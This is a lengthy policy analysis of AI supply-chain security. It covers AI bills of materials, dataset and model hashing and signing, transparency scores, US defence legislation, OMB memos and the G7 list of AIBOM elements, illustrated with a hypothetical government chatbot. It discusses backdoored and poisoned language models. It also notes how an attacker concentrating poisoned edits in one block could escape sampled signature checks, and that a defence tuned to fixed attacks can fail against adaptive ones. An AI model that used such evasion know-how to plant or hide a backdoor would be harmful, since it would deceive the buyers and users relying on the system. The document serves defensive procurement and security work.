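An automatic entry can be wrong. If the base model's developer put the wrong licence on the download page, the tool will copy the mistake.

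Tools can now produce much of a machine-readable record. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads settings and results from MLflow, a program developers use to log training runs, and uses a language model to write descriptions based on the project's code and documentation. In a test on eight open-source projects, Pepe and colleagues rated 59% of 124 fields as perfect and another 32% as good. The fields copied from logs were consistently right. The language model sometimes invented details and particularly struggled to describe limitations, which often depend on knowledge that isn't in the project's files.

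A limitation invented by a language model looks just like a real one, so a buyer should ask the supplier to mark any text the model wrote and to have a person check it. When AIGen can't determine a licence, it enters "NoAssertion", which at least shows that the licence is unknown.

A model that someone else trained is harder to document. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that when a large multinational company tried out the SPDX fields in 2024, it could fill only 40% of them automatically for third-party models. The integrator would probably have the same difficulty with the chatbot's base model.

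### Two questions to ask the record

Suppose researchers announce that a popular model, X, contains a backdoor. The agency's first question is whether its chatbot derives from X. With a good AIBOM, a program can answer it like this:

1. It searches the chatbot's components for X's name and hash. These components include the fine-tuned language model, the small model behind the search index and the moderation model.
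2. If X is listed as a component or as the base of one, the answer is yes, and the agency can restrict the chatbot or take it offline the same day.
3. If not, the program opens the AIBOM of each base model, looks for that model's own base, and continues until it reaches models that somebody trained from scratch.

This is much like searching an SBOM for Log4j, and it works for similar reasons. X has a name and a fixed file, and the integrator knew which file it was downloading, so recording it would have taken almost no effort.

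The agency can be fairly confident in a link to X that the records show, but it can rule one out only if every record in the chain is complete. The base model's developer may have distilled it from X without telling anyone, and the moderation company may not publish an AIBOM at all. In either case, the agency can conclude only that it has found no link to X.

The agency's second question is whether anyone tampered with the model's training data. The agency can hash its own copy of the letters and compare the result with the hash in the AIBOM. A match shows that the record refers to the same file. It doesn't prove that the integrator trained on that file, and the hashes would still match if someone had altered the letters before anyone computed a hash.

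The base model is harder to check because there is no list of sources and no hash to compare. Even a complete list would not reveal a few hundred poisoned documents. The integrator can answer the first question if it remembers the name of one file, but to answer the second, the base model's developer would have to examine an enormous number of documents for tampering it might not recognise.

Once researchers identify a bad dataset, the agency can answer the second question by searching for the dataset's name, just as it searched for X. If developers had published complete AIBOMs by December 2023, someone could have used them to list the image generators trained on LAION-5B. Agencies therefore have reason to ask suppliers for the names and hashes of datasets, even though these can't show that the data is clean.

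### What a signature proves

Anyone who can edit an AIBOM can replace one hash in it with another. Radanliev and colleagues warn that attackers could forge unsigned records or insert malicious dependencies without anyone noticing. To make such tampering detectable, a developer can sign both the model and its AIBOM. For each file, the developer computes a hash and combines it with a private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file.

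An agency can therefore use a valid signature to confirm whose key signed the weights and that nobody has changed them since. The signature provides no evidence about what happened before the signing, and the tampered SolarWinds Orion update carried the company's genuine signature.

Signing earlier steps as well gives a buyer more to check. Safronov and colleagues propose a framework called TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials), in which the developer signs hashes of each training dataset, the training code and the weights, in that order. Each record points back to the earlier ones. If someone later swaps the weights or edits a dataset, the hashes no longer match. TAIBOM also links the training code to its known vulnerabilities, so a buyer could find out which models a developer trained with a flawed library.

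Safronov and colleagues present TAIBOM as a way to detect data poisoning, but it can detect only changes made after a dataset is signed. If 250 poisoned pages were already in the dataset, the developer would sign them along with everything else. They acknowledge that "trusted" does not mean "secure" and that the scheme relies on data providers being trustworthy. They leave for future work how to withdraw signatures from datasets later found to be bad.

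Signing a dataset of several petabytes also takes a lot of computing, so the paper suggests signing a sample of the data instead. How well that works depends on how widely an attacker spreads the changes. Suppose the developer divides the data into blocks and signs a random 1% of them. An attacker who later alters one document in each of 250 blocks has about a 92% chance of changing at least one signed block. But if the attacker makes all 250 changes in the same block, the chance of detection is 1%.

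A dishonest developer could also sign one dataset and train on another. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) mentions several systems that try to prevent this by producing evidence during training. One of them, AICert, uses special hardware to tie the hashes of the datasets and the training settings to the resulting model. That would give the buyer good reason to believe that the developer had used the listed data, though the data could still be poisoned.

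### How complete the records are on Hugging Face

In July 2026 Erfan and colleagues tested how much of an AIBOM a tool could fill in from what developers had made public. They started with 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 that had more than 100 downloads. They ran OWASP's AIBOM generator on each one. The tool reads a model's page and files, writes a CycloneDX record and scores the record's completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3, and no record scored above 68.7.

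Even 54.3 makes the records look better than they are. Every record received full marks for the required fields, which cover things like the name of the format and a serial number for the record. Those fields and the basic details that identify the model provided nearly two-thirds of the average points before penalties. The fields that a buyer would care about more were often empty:

| Field | Share of records with an entry |
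|---|---|
| Name, type and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Information about training | 0% |

About three in five records named no dataset, so a search for a bad dataset would have missed any of those models that had used it. Almost every record had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than a placeholder. If a contract only required suppliers to complete every field, they could comply by entering placeholders.

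The zeros in the table are probably due more to the generator than to the developers. None of the nearly 98,000 records had an entry for intended use, but many developers do describe it, so the generator most likely failed to pick it up. Erfan and colleagues accept that the generator's extraction method may have affected which fields appeared. They also measured only whether a field had an entry, not whether the entry was true.

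The sample leaves out private models and those with few downloads, and 84% of the models in it generate text. The paper also gives no figure for how many records named a base model, the entry the agency would need to find out whether its chatbot derives from X.

Better-known developers leave out a lot too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

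### What closed suppliers disclose

Outsiders can't run a generator on a model that stays on its owner's servers, so they have to rely on what the company publishes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators. These include whether a company discloses the five largest sources of each kind of training data and which models its own model derives from, including any teacher used in distillation.

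The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers replaced many indicators and made some stricter, which may explain part of the fall. But some companies also stopped publishing some information. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training but withheld both figures in 2025, although it was still one of the three highest scorers.

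Training data was one of the subjects companies disclosed least about. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points on the four indicators about the model itself, which include the one on ancestry. If the chatbot's moderation company disclosed as little as these six, the agency could not answer even its first question from public information.

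The five companies with open weights scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones. But publishing weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish theirs, and they scored 32 and 26.

These scores are for models that were current in 2025, as listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). They include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The index also counts only what companies tell the public, and a large customer may be able to learn more under a confidentiality agreement.

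### Why suppliers withhold the origins of their data

The trade secrets that worried the Army's vendors can include data, since a developer may have spent years working out which sources to combine and how to filter them. The developer could still give the buyer a hash of a private dataset. The data can't be read from the hash, although someone who already has the same file could recognise the match.

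Some organisations also disclose far more than others. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index and still sells its models. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. Neither example shows that OpenAI or Google could disclose as much with little commercial harm, since IBM concentrates on business customers and a public project has less to protect. A supplier with real secrets could still agree to a review by an outside firm, as Foley suggests.

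Copyright suits give suppliers another strong reason not to disclose their data sources, since publishing a full list may give future plaintiffs evidence. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such suit, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. The same risk gives the agency a reason to ask for the list, because it could end up running a public service on a model whose supplier is in serious legal trouble. If the supplier's lawyers won't allow a list, the agency can ask for an indemnity, which would cover some of the legal risk but wouldn't show whether the data was safe.

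Suppliers can also argue that attackers would use the details. If an attacker knows that a developer regularly collects text from a small website, they can plant poisoned pages there before the next collection. This is a fair reason not to publish future sources or the exact rules for filtering them. It is a weaker reason to withhold the sources of data the developer has already used, because planting pages now can't change a finished model. It also isn't a reason to refuse to give a buyer the details in confidence.

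Often the supplier doesn't have the records. Rajbahadur and colleagues note that even ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two datasets long used to train image models, don't fully disclose where their images came from. An engineer at a start-up told them that the company usually put off documentation, which caused a lot of pain later. A contract can't recover records that were never kept, and a clause demanding them would encourage suppliers to make something up.

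But lost records are a much worse excuse for work that hasn't happened yet, because the integrator can hash the letters and log the base model on the day it starts training. The agency could therefore accept "unknown" for anything that happened before the contract, if the supplier states it openly, and refuse it for anything the supplier does afterwards.

Suppliers may also disclose little because few customers insist on it. On the transparency index's upstream indicators, which cover data, computing power and other inputs, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned on average about five times as many points as the other nine. Four companies is a very small sample, and one of them, Amazon, had only a middling overall score. Still, the gap suggests that an agency may get more than suppliers currently publish if it makes names and hashes a condition of bidding.

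## December 2025 to late 2026: Congress asks for AI security rules while the White House drops the common attestation

A U.S. agency can require bidders to supply names and hashes, but Congress and the White House largely decide whether it has to. In the winter of 2025–26, Congress told the Pentagon to write binding security rules for its AI contractors, but five weeks later the White House told agencies that they no longer had to collect the common software attestation.

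### What Congress told the Pentagon to write

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets US defence policy each year. Congress nearly always passes it, so members attach other technology rules to it. President Trump signed the act for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in that act, many of which are meant to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI.

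Section 1513 comes closest to an upstream requirement. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for the AI that the department acquires. The Secretary must then amend the Pentagon's contract rulebook, "or take other similar action", to make contractors follow those practices.

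The framework has to cover insider threats, counterfeit parts and data poisoning in the supply chain, tampering by adversaries, and the theft or accidental exposure of models and data. It must also cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Security should be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering could do. The strictest rules should give the most capable systems protection similar to that of national security systems, the networks that handle matters such as intelligence and military command.

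The section defines the technology it covers more fully than the guidance of 2023 and 2024 did. The definition includes source code, weights, training methods, the data used in development and the software used to evaluate whether a system is trustworthy. The duties apply only to a "covered entity", which is one that has a contract or other agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host such technology.

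If a military pay office bought the benefits chatbot, the integrator would be a covered entity. The developer that published the base model's weights would not, because it has no agreement with the Pentagon. The moderation company would probably fall outside too if it dealt only with the integrator. The new contract rules could reach it through flow-down, but section 1513 doesn't require that. The law therefore covers the base model's training data but places no duty on the developer, the only organisation that knows what the data contains.

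Congress also required the Pentagon's framework, as far as feasible, to extend existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, and to draw on NIST's 800 series of publications. That series includes the Secure Software Development Framework and its 2024 supplement for AI, so recommendations that were voluntary for AI developers in 2024 might become contract terms.

Tying the rules to certification suits some of the listed risks better than others. Certification covers how well a contractor protects sensitive information on its own systems. It extends fairly naturally to the servers that hold a model's weights, and an assessor could check who has access to them. It is less suited to data poisoning, because a contractor with perfectly secure servers can still download a poisoned dataset.

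The law firm Freshfields reads the act as giving the Pentagon detailed requirements. Section 1513 is detailed about the topics to cover, but it sets no test that a model must pass and doesn't define "data poisoning" or "adversarial tampering". It also tells the Secretary to weigh the benefits of each security requirement against how much it would slow AI development, so the section could be used to support either strict rules or almost none.

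The advocacy group ARI, which lobbied for the section, argues that it gives vendors a market incentive to adopt security by design. It could, because companies that want defence contracts would have to take the rules into account. But the incentive starts only once the Pentagon writes those rules, and Congress set no deadline.

### The related sections and their deadlines

Two other sections require the Pentagon to write its own AI policies. Section 1512 calls for a policy on the security and governance of all AI used in the department. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the policy must address jailbreaks, unauthorised access, counterfeit parts and data poisoning. Section 1533 creates a team to design a standard assessment for AI models and to write guidelines for evaluating models that the department might buy.

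| Section | What the Pentagon must produce | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A department-wide AI security and governance policy | 180 days after the act, so mid-June 2026 |
| 1513 | A security framework, then contract rules | None for either; a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | A standard assessment framework | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assessments of major AI systems already in use | 1 January 2028 |

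Section 1533 defines a "major" system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department, excluding systems used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. For example, a targeting tool with 40 trained operators could be exempt from the compulsory assessment while an office chatbot received one. They also criticise undefined phrases such as "ultimate use case-based risk", but accept that Congress had reason not to fix technical standards in a law that is hard to amend.

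Section 1532 of the act also bans certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek's. To catch a renamed model that someone fine-tuned from DeepSeek's published weights, a buyer needs a record of the model's lineage, which section 1513 doesn't require. The House version of the bill included a similar requirement, for an AI software bill of materials, as Friedman (2025) reported that July in *House lawmakers to mark up major defense policy bill*. Section 1513 as enacted doesn't include it.

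### What the Pentagon has delivered

Little progress was publicly visible by the middle of 2026. Section 1513's progress report goes to the defence committees, and the department doesn't have to publish it. In July, Basumallik and colleagues treated the framework as still to come and advised outside experts to watch for chances to comment on it. They also looked for signs of a separate committee on advanced AI, which the act required by 1 April, but as of 30 June no public document showed whether it existed. The Pentagon had no duty to announce the committee, so it may have been set up without public notice.

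Other instructions favoured speed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth declared in an AI strategy that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its purchasing so that it could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how this revision would fit with the purchasing guidelines due under section 1533. The faster process could easily be in place first, and the Pentagon would then sign many of its AI contracts before it had security terms to put in them.

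### Why the White House dropped the common form

OMB director Russell Vought took the opposite approach on 23 January 2026. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05; Vought, 2026) rescinded M-22-18 and its 2023 update. M-22-18 had required a common attestation from software producers. The new memo doesn't cancel section 1513, since a memo can't override an act of Congress.

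Vought mainly argues that no single method of assuring security suits every agency. He writes that the old policy imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He says it also kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and ignored insecure hardware.

It is fair to call the attestation "unproven", because nobody had shown that products from companies that signed it contained fewer flaws. But the memo offers no evidence that the new approach works better, and agencies had been collecting the attestation form for less than two years.

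Whether the attestation was "burdensome" depends on whether the burden includes the security practices it described or only the form itself. CISA estimated that the form took only a few hours. The practices cost far more, but they are the security work the form was meant to encourage, so if companies were spending heavily to make their attestations true, the policy was at least partly working. Companies that signed without doing the work would have spent little.

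The complaint about hardware is valid, particularly for AI, but it is a reason to add hardware to the policy and doesn't justify dropping software attestation.

Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and develop assurance policies that match their risks. The memo sets no deadline or minimum content for those policies. Agencies may keep using the common form and may write contracts that require a current SBOM on request, but the memo requires neither.

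Vought says that if an agency asks for SBOMs, its contracts with cloud providers should require one for the software running in production. This option is stronger than the 2021 minimum elements, which let cloud providers say only that they kept an SBOM internally. The benefits agency could use it to get a list of what runs on the moderation company's servers. The list might still leave out the moderation model, because the memo never mentions AI and an ordinary SBOM covers software packages. The agency would have to ask explicitly for an AIBOM.

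An agency that stops requiring attestation also loses one possible route to a False Claims Act case, unless its contract contains similar promises. If a supplier hasn't signed an attestation, a whistleblower can't show that it was false.

### One requirement or many

Every agency may now ask for something different, so the memo could add to the burdens it cites as a problem. Suppose a small integrator sells to 20 agencies. Under the common scheme, it could sign one form and give every agency a copy. Now it might receive 20 questionnaires with slightly different definitions of a serious vulnerability, and have to track what it had promised each agency. A large company can hire people to do this, but a small one may stop bidding.

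Agencies would have extra work too. Writing a good security clause takes people who understand both contracts and software, and few agencies have many of them. FAS found that agencies rarely ask AI-specific questions when buying, which suggests that many will use their new freedom to ask for very little. A supplier may also refuse an unusual demand from one agency that it would have accepted from the whole government.

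Different formats would also make records harder to combine. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular open-weight model, CISA might want to search every agency's AIBOMs for that model. The search would be quick if every AIBOM recorded the base model's name and hash in the same fields, but it could take weeks if half were in suppliers' own spreadsheets and the rest didn't exist.

But nearly every supplier had to be able to sign the common form, which is partly why its promises were so hedged. An agency buying a public chatbot needs jailbreak tests, while one buying a model that predicts when trucks need maintenance probably doesn't. With separate requirements, the first agency can add its tests now without waiting for a committee to agree. Agencies might also learn from one another which clauses work, although M-26-05 doesn't give anyone the job of comparing them.

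It would probably be better for agencies to share definitions and record formats but decide individually how much evidence they need. The benefits agency has good reason to choose its own limit on successful jailbreaks, but not to invent its own way of identifying a base model. Section 1513 is close to this arrangement for one department, since it calls for a single framework with requirements tailored to each contractor's work. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many civilian agencies, began drafting a common AI clause in March 2026.

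### The documents agencies must request for language models

The White House did keep one common list, for language models. OMB issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025, six weeks before the attestation memo. It carries out an executive order under which the language models agencies buy should be truthful and politically neutral. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

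At a minimum, an agency must request four things from the vendor:

1. An acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may and may not do with the model.
2. A model card, system card or data card, which describes the model, the wider product or the data behind it.
3. Guides or other resources that help people to use the product.
4. A way for users to report outputs that break the two principles.

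Agencies that need more detail can also ask about training, evaluations, controls around the model, and changes made by anyone other than the original developer. Information about those changes is the most useful for supply-chain security, because it could reveal that the chatbot's model passed through another company between the developer and the integrator, but it isn't on the minimum list.

The model card is the only one of the four required items that gives much information about how the vendor made the product. A typical card summarises the training process, known risks and test scores. It is a useful introduction to a model but weak evidence of security. The developer writes it and chooses what to include, normally without an outside check. The test scores tend to measure ability, which wouldn't expose a backdoor, and any score for resistance to jailbreaks may be based on a fixed list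 of attacks.

A card may also describe a different model from the one delivered. The chatbot's integrator could hand over an accurate card for openbase-8b, but it would predate the fine-tuning on the agency's letters, which could have weakened the model's refusals or taught it to give bad advice. The card also wouldn't cover the serving library or the search index. Unless the card includes a hash of the weights, the agency can't confirm that it describes the base model the integrator downloaded.

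M-26-04 was written to address bias, so these aren't failures of the memo. But an agency might treat the card as security documentation and ask for nothing more. With little extra work, it could require the integrator to add the hash and version of the delivered model, the date and author of each test, and a list of changes made since the base model's card was published. If the contract made the card part of the supplier's promises, a false entry would be a breach.

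### What Executive Order 14409 asks of suppliers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order is mostly about the damage hackers could do with advanced models and about using such models for defence. It imposes no obligations on AI suppliers.

It relies on voluntary cooperation with the developers of the strongest models. Officials must create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the head of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then offer the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Under the order, nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval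 of new models.

The test measures whether a model can break into other people's systems. A buyer of the benefits chatbot needs a different kind of security, which depends on where the training data came from and whether anyone planted a backdoor. The test doesn't check either, so a model could be found harmless and still be badly compromised. The chatbot's small base model would almost certainly not be a covered frontier model, so the government would not contact its developer or the integrator.

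The order could help with ordinary software. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm them and distribute patches faster. If the clearinghouse filters out duplicates and mistaken reports, the serving library's maintainers might produce fixes sooner. But the order directs a search for grants to fund tools that detect vulnerabilities. Given the backlog of unfixed flaws in the Glasswing ledger, money for repairs would probably have done more good.

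### Where the fiscal 2027 bill stands

The next defence act gives Congress another chance to write a requirement for AI components. According to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a Senate vote on 14 July 2026 to begin debate on its committee's bill failed, with 50 in favour and 46 against. The House passed its own version on 22 July. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both bills. The House released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two versions still differed. The bill was therefore not yet law, and its provisions could change.

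Section 234 of the December House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a pilot programme for tools that automatically monitor the security of data in AI systems. Such tools might show the pay office who can open the letters used for fine-tuning. They would be less help with data that somebody poisoned before the office received it.

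An earlier House draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, went further on reporting by proposing a programme to record, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including those that arise during procurement. The public registers hold little information about models, and the programme would start to fill that gap. The draft also proposed a framework for rapidly bringing new models onto Pentagon platforms, so the tension between speed and security continues in the new bill. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that a separate bipartisan Senate bill from October would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

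Representative Janelle Bynum of Oregon offered the most direct AIBOM proposal in June, as an amendment to the House bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026) would bar the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending any contract for goods or services that use AI unless the contractor first supplied an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". The contractor would also have to deliver an updated copy within 48 hours of a request. Many amendments never become law, but this one shows what a binding duty might involve. It would require much more than the list the Army dropped in 2024.

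If the pay office were buying the chatbot under these terms, the integrator could answer some parts far more easily than others:

| What the amendment asks for | What the integrator could supply |
|---|---|
| Name, version, supplier and licence of each model | All of it, if the moderation company cooperates |
| An "integrity reference" for each model, such as a hash | Yes for files it holds; no for the moderation model |
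| Model lineage | The base model's name, and further back only if that model's developer published it |
| Origin, creator and country of each training dataset | The agency's letters, but not the base model's data |
| Who changed each component, when and why | Its own changes, and the library's if the project keeps a public history |
| Permissions, credentials and safety filter settings | Its own, though an attacker would like to have them too |

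The fourth row is the main problem. The amendment lists minimum elements but, unlike the 2021 rules for ordinary SBOMs, provides no way to mark one as unknown. Read literally, it would stop the Pentagon from buying almost anything built on an open-weight model whose developer kept the data private. Contractors would be tempted to fill in the field with something vague, such as "public internet data". The amendment also covers any product that uses AI, with no exception for small purchases, so a word processor with an AI writing assistant would need the same paperwork as a weapon.

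Collecting the information in the last row would create a security risk. A hash or a model name gives an attacker fairly little help, but a file that describes an AI system's access paths and safety filters is close to a plan for attacking it. The Pentagon's chief AI office would receive such files from every contractor. The Bynum amendment addresses part of this risk by requiring guidance on strict access controls and secure storage, but that guidance would be due up to 180 days after the act became law. It would be safer to leave the filter settings with the contractor, where an inspector could examine them.

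A shorter version could keep the 48-hour rule and ask for the names, hashes and immediate parents of all models, along with the same details for any dataset the contractor used itself. It would let contractors openly answer "unknown" about older history. Most contractors could comply honestly, and within two days the Pentagon could find the products with a recorded link to a banned or compromised model.

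## May to July 2026: The G7 list of AI components and the dispute over what counts as a minimum

Bynum's amendment would have written its own list of AI components into law, although the G7's cybersecurity agencies had published one a month earlier. On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group released guidance on what an AIBOM, which it calls an "SBOM for AI", should contain. CISA and NCSC issued the guidance with their counterparts in Germany, Italy, France, Canada and Japan, in collaboration with the European Commission.

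The agencies had already published a concept paper, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (BSI, 2025). It explained what an AIBOM was for and gave examples of the groups of information it might hold. Germany's BSI and its Italian counterpart co-led the work, and experts from the agencies worked out the details between August 2025 and February 2026.

### What the seven clusters ask for

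The agencies sort the information into seven groups, which they call clusters. The clusters contain 50 elements in all.

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The AIBOM itself: who wrote it, when, with which tool and at what stage of development; also how components depend on or derive from one another |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole product: its parts, producer, version and intended use, and how data moves through it |
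| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, hash, producer, licence, design, training, limitations and lineage |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's name, hash, content, provenance, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of its hardware if one exists |
| Security properties | 4 | Protections, certifications, a security contact file and a link to known vulnerabilities |
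| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security scores, and operating figures such as uptime |

The list supplements the ordinary SBOM, so the integrator of the benefits chatbot would still have to list the serving library and the packages it depends on. The system cluster adds where the data goes, which a list of parts doesn't show. A properly completed entry should show the agency that every claimant's message travels to the moderation company's servers. The linked documentation may also show whether anyone keeps the messages or uses them to improve a model.

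Lineage has no element of its own, so it gets less attention than a buyer might want. The agencies mention it under "model description", along with the model's capabilities and weaknesses, and again under dependency relationships, where a supplier can record that one component is "largely derived from" another. A program can follow a formal link from the chatbot's model to openbase-8b, but it may well miss the connection if the integrator names openbase-8b only in a paragraph of description.

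The entry for dataset dependencies is similarly muddled. It covers both the software used to make a dataset and any earlier dataset it came from, but all the examples are of software. A supplier who followed the examples would list its labelling tools but not an earlier dataset such as LAION-5B, even if half the data came from it.

### Which elements a buyer could check

A program can check some of the elements, such as hashes and signatures. Others, such as dataset sensitivity and security controls, need an agreed vocabulary first, because two suppliers could describe the same thing in different words. Security metrics are harder still to check, because the field has no accepted way to measure how secure a model is. The entries below are invented.

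| Element | Possible entry for the chatbot | What the agency could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash value | `9f3a…c41e` | Compute it again from the delivered file |
| AIBOM author's signature | A signature made with the integrator's key | Check it automatically |
| Model version | 1.4 | Match it against the version in the contract, though only the hash ties that label to a particular file |
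| Dataset sensitivity | "Low: names removed" | Read it, but another supplier might call the same letters "sensitive" |
| Security controls | "Input and output filters" | Confirm that filters exist, but not compare them with a rival's |
| Security metrics | "98% robust" | Very little without the test behind the number |

A supplier could fill in the last entry truthfully and still mislead, because the agencies give robustness as an example of a security metric but don't specify a test. A defence like Spotlighting scores very well against a fixed set of attacks but very badly against adaptive ones, and the supplier could report either result.

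The element for known vulnerabilities doesn't help much with models either. A supplier can fill it with a fixed link to its own security page, which may well be empty for a fine-tuned model.

The agencies also write that all the clusters except the metadata are equally important. That is hard to accept for supply-chain security, because a buyer can use a hash to find every copy of a compromised model, while uptime and response speed don't show where a component came from.

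### Why autonomy was left out

The working group considered adding an element for how much an AI system can decide or do on its own. This would help a buyer estimate the damage a compromise could cause. For the chatbot, that damage depends largely on whether the model can open claims records.

The group agreed that autonomy matters for cybersecurity but decided against a separate element for it, because countries may deal with it differently, including through safety rules. This reason looks more diplomatic than technical. A buyer can make up for the omission fairly easily by asking for a list of the actions each model may take. Such a list would probably be more useful than an autonomy rating, since an auditor can compare it with the system's actual permissions.

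### Can a minimum be optional?

The agencies call their elements "minimum" but also "not mandatory". In *Driving AI Transparency*, a June policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object to using both descriptions. Allan Friedman ran the US government's work on SBOMs, first at NTIA and then at CISA, and Nick Leiserson is a former White House official. They count 48 elements rather than 50, but the difference doesn't affect their argument.

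They make three complaints. First, the G7 list is optional, so it can't set a minimum, whereas the 2021 SBOM elements were those considered necessary for an SBOM to do its job. Second, some of the G7 elements, such as "security controls" and "model input-output properties", are open-ended. Third, the agencies drafted the list among themselves, without the broad participation that had won support for SBOMs. When the list came out, Friedman said more bluntly in CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, "These aren't the minimum elements."

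The complaint that the G7 list sets no minimum combines two questions that a contract would treat separately: whether anyone has a legal duty to produce an AIBOM, and whether a record with no hash in it still counts as one. An official document can define the record without imposing the duty. CISA and its partners did this for ordinary SBOMs in July 2026, when they set out a baseline that an SBOM should meet but created no new requirements. The G7 agencies only "suggested" that an AIBOM include the elements, so a supplier that filled in 12 of the 50 could still plausibly call the result an AIBOM. Friedman and Leiserson are therefore right about the effect, but it results from the word "suggested" more than from the words "not mandatory".

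Open-ended fields would remain a problem even if the list were compulsory. A supplier could comply by writing "filters" under security controls, and the buyer would have no basis for rejecting the entry.

The agencies have a reasonable defence. CISA told CyberScoop that the elements reflect the consensus of G7 experts and will expand as the technology changes. France's ANSSI, in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), presents the list as what people can reasonably expect from an AIBOM, and even calls the contents "minimum requirements". Seven governments with different laws probably couldn't have agreed on anything binding in seven months. An open process might also have been much slower, since the one behind the SPDX fields for AI took about three years.

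Some AIBOM tool builders were also more positive than Friedman. Dmitry Raidman of security company Cybeats estimated that the list covers 80 to 90% of what is needed, and said it provided a clear baseline where there had been none. Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber called it a strong step but worried about how easily organisations could implement it. Both have built AIBOM generators, so they stand to gain from a list that customers can cite.

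The list may still gain some force. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) points out that voluntary cybersecurity guidance often ends up in contracts, security questionnaires and insurance forms. If that happens here, buyers will enforce elements that the agencies never meant to be enforceable, and the vague ones will cause most of the disputes.

### A shorter list

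Friedman and Leiserson propose a smaller core as a starting point for discussion. It consists of a full SBOM, plus nine fields for each dataset and nine for each model.

| | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name; version or date; location | Name; version; identifiers |
| Integrity | A hash or equivalent | A hash or equivalent |
| Rules on use | Licence; sensitivity | Licence |
| Background | Supplier; creator; supporting documents | Supplier; original developer; lineage; supporting documents |
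| Useful, but not ready for broad requirements | Underlying sources; lineage; country of origin; processing history | The model's role in the system |

The core distinguishes between the developer who first made a model and the supplier from whom the integrator obtained it. The G7 list has an element for the producer but none specifically for the supplier. In May 2026, according to the security company ReversingLabs, a malicious model on Hugging Face that posed as an OpenAI release reached 244,000 downloads before it was taken down. An integrator fooled by it would have entered "OpenAI" as the producer. If the integrator had also been required to enter the account that supplied the file, someone might have noticed that the account wasn't OpenAI's.

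Friedman and Leiserson include a model's lineage in the core, but not a dataset's. This fits what suppliers are likely to know. The chatbot's integrator knows which base model it downloaded but can't know which older datasets that model's developer combined.

The shorter list doesn't entirely avoid the vocabulary problem. It includes data sensitivity, for which Friedman and Leiserson admit there is no universal scheme. They think a list of tags that people could add to would probably work. They also concede that a hash is awkward for something like a shared folder of documents, and they accept any cryptographic identifier that shows which version was used.

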